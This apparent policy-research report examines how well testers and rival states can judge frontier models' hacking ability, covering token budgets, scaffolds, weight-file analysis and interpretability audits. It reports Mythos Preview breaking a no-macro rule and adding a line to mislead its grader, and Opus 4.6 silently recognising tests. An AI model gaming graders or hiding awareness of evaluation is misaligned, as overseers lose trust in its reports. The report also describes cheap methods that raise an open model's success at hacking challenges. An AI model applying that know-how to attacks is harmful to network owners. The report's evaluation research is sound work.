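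Larger budgets did not always help this much. Until late 2025, many models stopped making progress early in a run because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from errors. AISI and the security company Irregular then found that newer models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed.

Even AISI's token budgets may be too small to show the best these models can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. The success rates of all ten were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. When a model is still improving at the limit, its score is only a lower bound on what it can do.

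Cost is not a good reason to use a small token budget in most of these tests. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI around $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model, which is trivial for a state. Building realistic targets and paying people to improve the scaffold and check the results cost more.

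### Repeated attempts

An attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of independent attempts has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a 97 per cent chance in ten. An attacker who can keep retrying could therefore rely on a model that fails most of the time.

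In real tests, repeated attempts help less than the formula predicts. In the original InterCode set-up, GPT-4o solved about 30 per cent of the challenges in one attempt and 50 per cent in ten, where the formula gives 97 per cent. The formula assumes that every challenge is equally hard for the model, and these challenges probably weren't. An inspector who knows only that a model succeeds 30 per cent of the time on average cannot tell how much repetition will help. In the extreme case, the model always succeeds against 30 per cent of targets and never against the rest, and repetition does not help at all. If it instead has a 60 per cent chance against half of the targets and no chance against the other half, five attempts give a success rate of 49 per cent.

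Attempts can also fail to be independent because the target changes between them. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset from those that keep the effects of earlier attempts. AISI can restore its range after every run. A company's network may lock an account after several wrong passwords or block the attacker's address, and an alert defender may repair the flaw, so the attacker might get only one good attempt. But an attacker with a copy of the target's software can practise on it in private as often as they like, then use the working exploit on the real target.

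Wei and colleagues also measured how much an attacker could gain from a small amount of computing. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 36 of the InterCode challenges. It solved 58 per cent in a single attempt. With eight hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, at a cost of less than $36, they could raise that to over 80 per cent, a relative gain of more than 40 per cent. They assumed the attacker had no help from a stronger model or a human expert.

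The most effective method did not change the weights. After each failure, the model received the record of the attempt and wrote a better prompt for the next one. This worked better than simply repeating the attempt, but part of the 40 per cent still comes from having several attempts, because the baseline had only one. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful runs. This improved its results on new challenges, but it did change the weights. Allowing more rounds in a run had diminishing returns, partly because the agent sometimes kept repeating the same command.

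Attackers can use such methods because success in hacking is usually easy to recognise. A password, for example, either works or doesn't, so nobody has to judge which of ten answers is right. In fields without such a clear signal, extra attempts may help less because it is harder to tell which answer is right.

With a fixed number of tokens, the tester must also choose between one long run and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on benchmarks outside hacking. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, splitting 10 million tokens among ten attempts raised average success from 66 to 72 per cent. With less than about 5 million tokens, one long attempt was better. The newest models gained least from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. On The Last Ones, ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would have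 produced no complete attack, because every model needed at least 30 million in a single run.

### Owners have to run their models too

A model's developer has its weights, code, training data and full training record, so it is better placed than anyone else to judge the model's hacking ability without running it. Yet on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. It assigned the model to that level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. The uncertainty in August suggests that OpenAI could not determine the model's hacking ability from the weights alone.

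OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability by running them. For a test, it can switch off its own classifiers, pay for a lot of compute and build a scaffold that suits the model. A rival with a copy of the weights could in time acquire some of these testing advantages.

Anthropic let AISI test two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its results on the older one would probably improve with a larger budget. It also observed that a later version of the same model can noticeably change its estimate of what the best models can do. An owner of the weights therefore has to repeat the tests as training continues. It can do so as often as it likes, but it has to pay for each round.

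### Do the weights still matter most?

Hacking ability still depends on the model as well as on how it is run, so these experiments do not show that a clever scaffold can turn any model into a dangerous hacker. On The Last Ones, with the same limit of 100 million tokens, the older Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before the limit, apparently because it had reached the end of its ability, so more tokens would probably not have helped. With only 2.5 million tokens per task, Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, compared with about 2 hours for the best models of 2026.

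The InterCode results also suggest that hacking ability depends on the model itself. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini reduced the number of challenges solved by ten, more than any other change in the table. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that a year later OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking contests, ahead of 93 per cent of the human entrants. Better prompts alone would probably not have taken GPT-4o that far.

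A better set-up can outweigh a difference between models. GPT-4o-mini solved 71 challenges in the improved scaffold, with o1-preview writing its plans. GPT-4o, the stronger model, had solved only 43 in the original scaffold, even with ten attempts. Someone comparing these results without knowing about the scaffolds would rank the models in the wrong order.

Many published comparisons don't separate the effect of a model's weights from the effect of its agent software. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated attacks, runs GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own agent software and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's. It runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Anthropic's too, because the benchmark had none from DeepSeek. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored badly, the cause might be its weights or software that doesn't suit them. The benchmark also stops every agent after a fixed number of steps, which penalises a model that would succeed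 with more.

A test that is too easy can hide differences between weights. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview looked alike on several early benchmarks because both scored close to the maximum, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Harder benchmarks later showed the gap.

The share of a model's hacking ability that comes from its weights is not fixed, because the weights also determine how much the model gains from everything else. Suppose that a larger token budget raises one model's success rate from 10 to 15 per cent and another's from 20 to 50 per cent. The gap between them grows from 10 to 35 percentage points, although neither model's weights have changed. AISI finds a pattern of this kind in its data, with newer models gaining more from extra tokens. It says it cannot precisely separate the contributions of scaffold and model, but its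 comparisons of models in similar scaffolds suggest that the ability to use a large budget comes mainly from the model.

We could define the capability of the weights themselves as the highest success rate that any set-up can achieve with them against a given target. The definition needs limits, because a scaffold could contain a finished attack that the model only has to start. If we restricted the scaffold to general tools and set a maximum cost, the result would depend only on the weights, the target and those limits. Nobody knows how to calculate this highest success rate, and every test gives a lower bound for it. The bound rises when someone finds a better set-up, which can happen months after the developer has released the weights.

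This is why a model's weights limit how well it can perform but don't determine a single score. A rival who gets a poor result also has to consider that the owner has had longer to practise and may already have found a better way to run the model.

### What an operation needs besides the model

Even an accurate success rate on a range does not predict what a state could do with the model. Agents in AISI's ranges start with access to the target's network. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, the agent also starts with access. In one scenario it is on an ordinary workstation where an administrator is logged in, and in the other it has administrator's rights on a server. Real attackers have to get in first, perhaps with a stolen password or a flaw in an internet-facing machine, and this may be the hardest part of the operation.

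The attacker also needs infrastructure, including chips to run the model for tens of millions of tokens at a time and servers from which to attack without being identified. People still have to choose the targets and decide how to use the access they gain. In AISI's tests, the testers told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it the network access it needed. A state with experienced operators could give an agent better instructions than a novice could, and would be more likely to notice when it was making no useful progress.

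Finally, an operation needs a target with weaknesses. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and lack much of the security software that companies often use, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI plans to add defenders to its ranges.

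A rival state knows more than the model's owner does about some of the possible targets, because they are its own networks. If it can run the model, it can test the model on copies of those networks. It can also repair known flaws and watch for intruders even if it can't run the model, and this lowers the model's chances of breaking in, whatever is in the weights.

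## What can be learned from the file without running the model?

A rival that has the weight file can learn a good deal about the model without running it. The model's size and design are the easiest to establish, followed by which earlier model, if any, it was derived from. General quality is harder to judge, and a particular skill such as hacking is harder still.

### Size, family and training compute

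The file's header lists the name and shape of every tensor. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers has 129,280 rows and 7,168 columns, so it contains about 927 million weights. An inspector can get the model's total of 1.6 trillion weights by doing the same multiplication for every tensor, allowing for the way the file packs its four-bit numbers, and adding up the results. The weights take up 865 gigabytes, so running the model would require at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

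The number of layers, the width, the vocabulary size and the number of experts often identify a model's family, because two developers rarely arrive at the same combination independently. Fine-tuning normally leaves the tensor shapes unchanged. If the shapes in a file match those of a published model, the file probably contains that model or a descendant of it, although a developer may have copied the design and trained it from scratch. An owner can easily rename the tensors, but disguising their shapes takes more work because the model's code still has to multiply them.

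The shapes do not quite settle how many weights are active at a time. They show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts to choose from in a layer, but the number it chooses for each token, six, is a setting in the configuration file or the code. An inspector who knows this setting can estimate how much computation the first, large-scale stage of training took:

training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens.

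For every token, each active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. If the inspector guesses that DeepSeek used 20 trillion tokens, the estimate for 49 billion active weights is 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would take about 470 years to perform them, and 10,000 such chips would take 17 days.

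The file does not contain the token count, so the estimate is only as accurate as the guess at that number. DeepSeek's paper gives 33 trillion tokens, which raises the estimate to 9.7 × 10²⁴. Mistral Large 4 has 52 billion active weights, and a guess of 20 trillion tokens gives an estimate of 6.2 × 10²⁴. An inspector with only these two files could not tell which model took more computation to train.

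The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. A developer could train a model this way on thousands of simulated break-ins without changing the shape of any tensor, so the estimate would stay the same. The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview probably had identical shapes too, although only the newer one completed AISI's Cooling Tower range.

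### Tracing a model's ancestry

To distinguish a descendant from a copied design, the inspector has to compare the weights themselves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, describe a method that needs no input data and that they tested on a collection of up to 499 models. For each weight matrix *W*, they calculate the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*, which are the squares of the matrix's singular values. They then summarise the larger half of these eigenvalues in one number:

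α = 1 + *k* / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ₀),

where the sum runs over the *k* largest eigenvalues and λ₀ is the next one down. If a small matrix has the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, then *k* is 2 and α is 1 + 2/(ln 4 + ln 2), or 1.96. If the two largest were only 2 and 1.5, α would be 2.82. A low α therefore means that the matrix stretches inputs much more in a few directions than in the others, which statisticians call a heavy tail. Reordering the units does not change α, and neither does multiplying the whole matrix by a constant.

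A standard language model has seven kinds of matrix in each layer, so a model with 32 layers has a signature of 224 numbers. The method compares how α rises and falls through the layers of two models, and matches an unknown model to the base model it resembles most. Meta's Llama-3.1 has almost the same spectrum as Tulu-3, which other developers made by post-training Llama-3.1. Both have an α of about 2.85. The older Llama-2 has a clearly different spectrum.

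Zhang and colleagues find that post-training barely changes the signature. This makes the signature useful for tracing a model's ancestry but a poor measure of its hacking skill, because a developer may add much of that skill in post-training.

They also use the signature to estimate a new model's benchmark scores, by taking a weighted average of the scores of the models with the most similar signatures. They regard the signature as a useful proxy for broad trends in performance. However, a model would probably get almost the same estimate before and after heavy training in hacking. And because an average cannot be higher than the highest score in it, the method could never identify a model that hacks better than all its predecessors, which is the kind of model a rival state would most want to know about.

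### Signs of good training

Researchers had looked for signs of quality in these spectra for years. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) combined each layer's α with its largest eigenvalue and averaged the results over the network. In nearly every class of model it examined, a lower average went with better accuracy. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) used a tool called WeightWatcher to extend the work to many more models. The plain average of α was worse than the combined measure at predicting trends within a series of models of different depths, but it could distinguish well-trained models from badly trained ones.

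According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), the language model's developers also ran WeightWatcher on successive checkpoints during one stage of post-training. They looked for values of α between 2 and 6, the range that earlier studies had associated with well-trained layers. Unlike a foreign inspector, they already knew what the model was and how it was trained.

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, tried to explain the pattern. They derived a measure of quality that needs only the last layer's weights. With the best choice of its one adjustable setting, the measure is, apart from a constant,

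½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues).

For the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, the two means are 2 and 1.68. The measure tracked test accuracy in image classifiers and in two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen3.5. But the derivation drops several terms that cancel only when the models being compared have the same training data. It also assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that large language models often do not. The theory therefore does not fully explain why the measure tracked accuracy in language models. The measure also depends only on the eigenvalues, so it cannot detect the rewiring that Kumar and Najan used.

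The relationship between a model's spectrum and its performance can change direction depending on how the model was trained. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) compares spectral measures with robustness, meaning how well a model performs on data unlike its training data. The best spectral measure had a rank correlation with robustness of −0.89 among protein models trained to fill in gaps, while the best measure among those trained to predict the next element of a sequence had a correlation of +0.82. An inspector who did not know how a model was trained might therefore mistake a sign of good performance for a sign of poor performance.

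### Learning the relationship from many networks

Researchers can train a predictor of accuracy on the weights of many networks whose accuracy they already know, instead of choosing one statistic in advance. This is a form of weight-space learning. For *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, 30,000 on each of four image datasets. The networks shared an architecture with 4,970 weights but differed in settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

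For each of a network's four layers, the researchers calculated the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the weights. They calculated the same seven statistics for the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. This gave 56 numbers per network. A predictor trained on half of the networks then estimated the accuracy of the other half from these numbers alone.

The predictions had *R*² scores between 0.984 and 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The 56 statistics worked better than the full list of weights, and much better than the training settings, which gave scores between 0.918 and 0.935.

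These results are impressive, but part of the task was easy. On three of the four sets of images, the most common accuracy was around 10 per cent, which is what guessing gives with ten equally common classes. Many of the training runs had evidently failed, and a failed run is easy to recognise from the weights. In one large group of networks, the biggest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in every network that performed near chance and above 0.1 in all the others. A company is unlikely to release a frontier model whose training has failed, so recognising failed runs would not help an inspector much.

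The predictor did less well on networks unlike those it was trained on. When Unterthiner and colleagues applied it to small networks trained on a different set of images, its estimates of accuracy could be far off, but it still ranked roughly 80 to 90 per cent of pairs correctly. They then tried it on 216 much larger networks of another design, in three widths. It ranked about 64, 80 and 66 per cent of pairs correctly by test accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

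Kumar and Najan ran a stricter test in November 2026, with 60 networks that classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and 60 that classified small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each set had four families, each with a different activation function (the nonlinear function applied between layers). The predictor estimated a network's accuracy from the norms (overall sizes), quantiles and singular values of each layer's weights. It was tested on new networks from families in its training data, and separately on a family left out of that data. The table gives the average error in percentage points of accuracy.

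| Networks to predict | From weight statistics | Guessing the family's average | Guessing the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, known families | 7.5 | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-10, new family | 19.4 | not possible | 15.3 |
| MNIST, known families | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, new family | 2.2 | not possible | 1.6 |

On CIFAR-10, predictions from the weight statistics had 39 per cent less error than guessing the overall average, for models from familiar families. Most of this gain came from telling the families apart, since guessing each family's average was almost as accurate. For models from a new family, the predictions were worse than a constant guess. On the digits, they were never better than a constant guess.

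The predictor was trained on only a few dozen networks, while the 2020 study used 15,000 for each set of images, so more networks might have given better results. But anyone trying to predict the abilities of frontier models would also have few models to train on, and the most interesting models would often have a new design.

### What an adapter's weights reveal

Weight statistics work best when the networks being compared have almost everything in common. Many people adapt a published model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The adapted model uses *W* + *BA* in place of a weight matrix *W*, where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. For a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, a full set of changes would have 9 million numbers, but if *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the adapter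 needs only 48,000.

In *W2T* (March 2026), Han, Neri and colleagues asked whether a predictor could determine from these numbers alone what an adapter does and how well it does it. One difficulty is that many different pairs of matrices *A* and *B* have the same product *BA*. Doubling every number in *B* and halving every number in *A* leaves *BA* unchanged, as do infinitely many other changes. A predictor that learns from the raw numbers may therefore treat two equivalent versions of the same adapter as different.

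One method breaks an adapter's weight change, the matrix product *BA*, into a standard set of parts. Each part has an input direction, an output direction and a singular value that gives its strength. Different pairs of *B* and *A* with the same product give the same parts, apart from minor ambiguities such as the signs of the directions. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then takes the parts as input and learns to predict a property of the adapter.

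Performance prediction was tested with 10,000 adapters made for Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. All were trained on the same school science questions, but with different training settings. On adapters it had not seen, the predictor's average error was 0.32 percentage points of accuracy, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. A simple network that used the raw numbers had an average error of 1.29 points. Even that error is small, which suggests that most of the adapters had similar scores, but the predictor's accurate ranking is still an achievement.

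Results on what an adapter had learned were more mixed. The researchers made 10,177 adapters for an image-generating model, each trained on photographs of one person. The predictor inferred attributes of the person, such as grey hair, with a score of 90, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For 20,000 language adapters, each trained on one short text, it scored only 61 at inferring the text's emotion.

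In a third test, the researchers used the predictor from the science questions to search 1,296 adapters for ones that matched a given task. It scored 99 out of 100 on harder science questions and 88 on programming problems, but 25 on school mathematics. A random ranking would score about the same as that last result, because about a quarter of the adapters belonged to each task.

Within each of these experiments, all the adapters modified the same base model, with one exception. In that test, a predictor developed on version 1.4 of the image model lost very little accuracy when applied to version 1.5. The two versions are closely related, so this is weak evidence that the method would work across different companies' models. Han and colleagues also warn against treating such tools as definitive judgments of a model's capability, intent or safety.

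A similar method might help if a state fine-tuned a public model for hacking and a rival obtained the resulting weights. The rival could subtract the public weights and study the difference. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights*, a workshop abstract, reports that fine-tuned weights carry information about the examples used to train them. With a closed model, the rival would usually have no base weights to subtract, because the developer does not publish them.

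### Why the methods do not yet reach frontier hacking ability

A predictor of hacking ability would have to learn from many models with known scores on hacking tests. Han and colleagues' survey of weight-space learning lists collections of up to 1.7 million small image classifiers. The transformer collection it describes has ten base models, all for images, and 240 fine-tuned versions. AISI's study of token budgets covers only ten language models. With 56 statistics and ten models, even a linear formula could almost always fit the ten scores exactly, and it would fit ten random numbers just as well.

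Architectures also keep changing, and according to the survey, most predictors handle only one type of network. Attempts on large models typically use only some of the weights or use models with too little training. Researchers are now trying to learn from the models that people upload to public sites, according to the abstract of an invited ICML talk on *Weight Space Learning*. This would provide far more examples, but most would be variants of a few base models, and few would have hacking scores. Other researchers replace the regression with a language model. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) mentions one such approach, Weight Oracles, but the results it cites are for small transformers.

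A state could instead create its own examples by making 10,000 adapters for one large model and testing each one. At about $3,500 per model for AISI's tasks, the scores alone would cost about $35 million. A state could afford this but would have little reason to do it, because a state that can run the model to produce the scores can also test the one adapter it cares about for $3,500. The expense would be worthwhile only if the state had a great many adapters to screen.

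The scores would also apply only to the set-up used in the test, since the same weights can do much better or worse in another scaffold. A predictor trained on them would, at best, be right for that set-up. An image classifier's accuracy on a fixed set of pictures doesn't depend on a scaffold, which is one reason researchers could predict it so well.

If a file from an unknown source has the same tensor shapes as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and almost the same spectral signature, an inspector could report that the model very probably descends from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that it needs at least 11 large chips, and that its first stage of training took roughly 10²⁵ operations, based on DeepSeek's published token count. The inspector could reasonably add that the model's general ability is probably close to its parent's, and use the parent's published hacking scores as a first estimate. If the shapes matched no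 known model, the inspector could offer only a rough class of general ability, based on size and probable training compute. In either case, the inspector could not rule out that the owner had since trained the model to be much better at breaking into networks.

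## Can interpretability find a skill such as hacking inside a model?

Weight statistics can identify a model's family, but they do not show what happens inside the model when it processes vulnerable code. Interpretability researchers study these internal processes, and developers now apply some of their methods to frontier models. If hacking ability had a recognisable internal form, an inspector could look for that form instead of building a cyber range to test the model.

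All the main interpretability methods require running the model. The inspector gives the model text, records its activations and tries to explain them. One method splits up the weights instead, but it still has to run the model on a large amount of text to find where to split them. A rival who can only read the weights file therefore can't use any of these methods.

### Probes and dictionaries

A linear probe is the simplest tool. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model distinguishes code that copies data safely from code that doesn't. The inspector collects labelled examples of both, runs the model on them and records the list of activations *h* at one layer. A standard statistical procedure then finds a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

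*w* · *h* + *b*

is positive for the unsafe examples and negative for the safe ones. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *w* would have 7,168 numbers. The probe is cheap, but it detects only what the inspector has thought to label. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with about 9 billion weights, to recognise prompts from users who wanted to do harm. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model past its refusals) that were absent from the training set, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. The probes classified the test prompts almost perfectly. Gemma's activations therefore contain information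 about whether a user wants to do harm, but the probes do not reveal how the model computes or uses it.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where nearly all the coefficients *a* are zero for any one token. The aim is to undo superposition, the packing of many features into few numbers. A person or another model then looks at the texts that give a direction a large coefficient and labels it, perhaps as "unchecked copying".

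The sum never equals *h* exactly. Researchers can measure the loss by replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's version and checking how well the model still predicts text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) recounts a test of this kind on one layer of GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million directions. The altered model predicted text no better than GPT-4 would have after 10 per cent of its pretraining (the first, large-scale stage of training). Predictions improve only slowly late in training, so the altered model was far from useless, but it had lost much of what distinguishes a strong model from a mediocre one.

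The directions may also not be the model's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial data with known features, and it recovered only 9 per cent of them.

Smith and colleagues expected a few dictionary directions to detect harmful intent more reliably than an ordinary probe, because they would be less affected by accidental patterns in the training examples. A single direction could not fit even the training examples. About 20 could, but they did worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder on chat text closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's version of the activations, which suggests the autoencoder had lost relevant information. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues likewise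 found that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had seemed to have an advantage.

The DeepMind team responded by giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but kept them as a tool for exploration. The team had already used them to find that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have separated the prompts by these differences instead of by harmfulness.

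A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to imitate a step of the computation, predicting the activations after the step from those before it. Researchers can also link features across layers in an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to one output token. The estimate uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number changes another.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such a graph on Claude Opus 4.6. Testers had asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, and had rigged the tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model was reading the question, and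 it later outweighed the feature for the 92 in the tool's result. This is a plausible explanation of one token after one prompt, but an attack on AISI's range takes tens of millions of tokens. Even if an inspector could make a graph for each token, they would first have to run the whole attack to produce the tokens.

### Explanations in plain words

Other researchers train language models, called activation oracles, to answer questions such as "What language is this text in?" from another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built several for Opus 4.6. Rewording a question could raise or lower the oracles' scores by 10 per cent, and some of their answers were fabricated but very confidently worded.

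The same researchers' natural-language autoencoder works without a question:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers take the list *h* for one token at a middle or late layer.
2. A fine-tuned copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives *h* in place of a token and writes a description of up to 500 tokens.
3. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a new list *ĥ*.
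4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that bring *ĥ* close to *h*, and adjusts the reconstructor for the same purpose.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average list. For Opus 4.6 and two smaller Claude models, the fraction was between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions lost 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations.

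The descriptions do capture something the model uses. When the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit, and the model used that rhyme in the second line. The researchers then replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, used the reconstructor to work out the corresponding change in the activations, and applied it. The model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time.

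However, the descriptions also make false claims about the text at a substantial rate. Training does not directly penalise this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the fraction of variance compares lists of numbers and does not check whether a claim is true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor had to pick the true account of an activation from a set that also contained false ones. When the false accounts described other activations, the monitor picked the true one in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four claims changed, it picked the true one only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

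An inspector could therefore learn from a description that a model is processing a memory error, but not know whether to believe a further claim that the model has found a way to exploit it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) reports extensions to the method that reduce the number of false claims and handle long transcripts better. It also reports that longer training can make the descriptions less useful in some audits.

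Cost is another limit. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about $2,600 at $4.50 per chip-hour, which is negligible for a state. Using the trained system on a long operation is much more expensive. A complete attack on The Last Ones needs at least 30 million tokens, and describing each one in 500 tokens would produce at least 15 billion more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

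A cheaper method appeared in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its authors call it the Jacobian lens. They ran Claude models on a thousand prompts and calculated how a small change to the activations at one layer would, on average, change the model's final activations for the same token and later ones. The averages form a matrix *J* for each layer. For any new list *h*, the lens calculates

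*U* · norm(*J h*),

where norm rescales the list and *U* is the model's own last matrix, which turns a list into scores for the vocabulary. The highest scores belong to the words that these activations tend to make the model say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a piece of code with a bug in it, the lens revealed that the model had noticed the bug before it wrote anything.

A few such words can account for only part of the activations, which the researchers call the J-space. This part never made up more than 10 per cent of the variance, but it strongly influences what the model can report. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then replaced its choice with another. When they changed only the J-space part of the concept, the new choice appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they changed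 the much larger remainder. Anthropic reports that Claude could still hold a normal conversation when researchers suppressed its J-space, but lost its higher-order functions. The lens may therefore be well suited to following deliberate reasoning, but it leaves out most of the variance, and in its basic form it covers only concepts that a single token can express.

### What developers have used these methods for

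Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. One audit examined why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, and the researchers then found faulty training examples that explained the behavior. In a training run, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros but used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead the grader.

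The researchers also checked whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. They examined descriptions for 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5 per cent of the transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. Nine of the 16 evaluations tested capability. For one programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the descriptions sometimes included its name.

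These audits examine what a model is trying to do and whether it recognises a test. They affect judgements of capability only indirectly, by giving testers a reason to recheck a score if the model recognised the test. A description that names the benchmark does not include the model's score. The evidence for Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from running it on tasks and cyber ranges.

### Splitting the weights into parts

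Parameter decomposition comes closest to reading the weights. It tries to divide them into parts that each do one simple job. The difficulty is that a matrix can be divided in endlessly many ways. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), for example, is the sum of these three simple matrices:

- rows (1, 0) and (0, 0)
- rows (0, 0) and (0, 1)
- rows (1, 1) and (1, 1)

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is also the sum of two others, one with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5) and one with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Researchers can't tell from the original four numbers which division matches the way the network works. To choose between them, they have to run the network and see which parts it needs on which inputs.

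Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces of the form *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are lists of numbers. Each piece responds to one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows, which leaves room for superposition. As the model processes text, a helper network estimates how much each token needs each piece, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training software then partly or wholly removes pieces that the token supposedly doesn't need, either at random or by searching for the combination of removals that changes the output most. It adjusts the pieces so that the output stays nearly the same while each token needs as few of them as possible.

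They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, about a 24,000th of the number in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The method divided 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 had any effect. Processing a token required 205 of them on average. The table shows how well the divided model predicted text, with a lower loss being better. The last column gives the share of its training that the undivided model had completed when it reached the same loss.

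| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces removed to a random degree | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an estimated need above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

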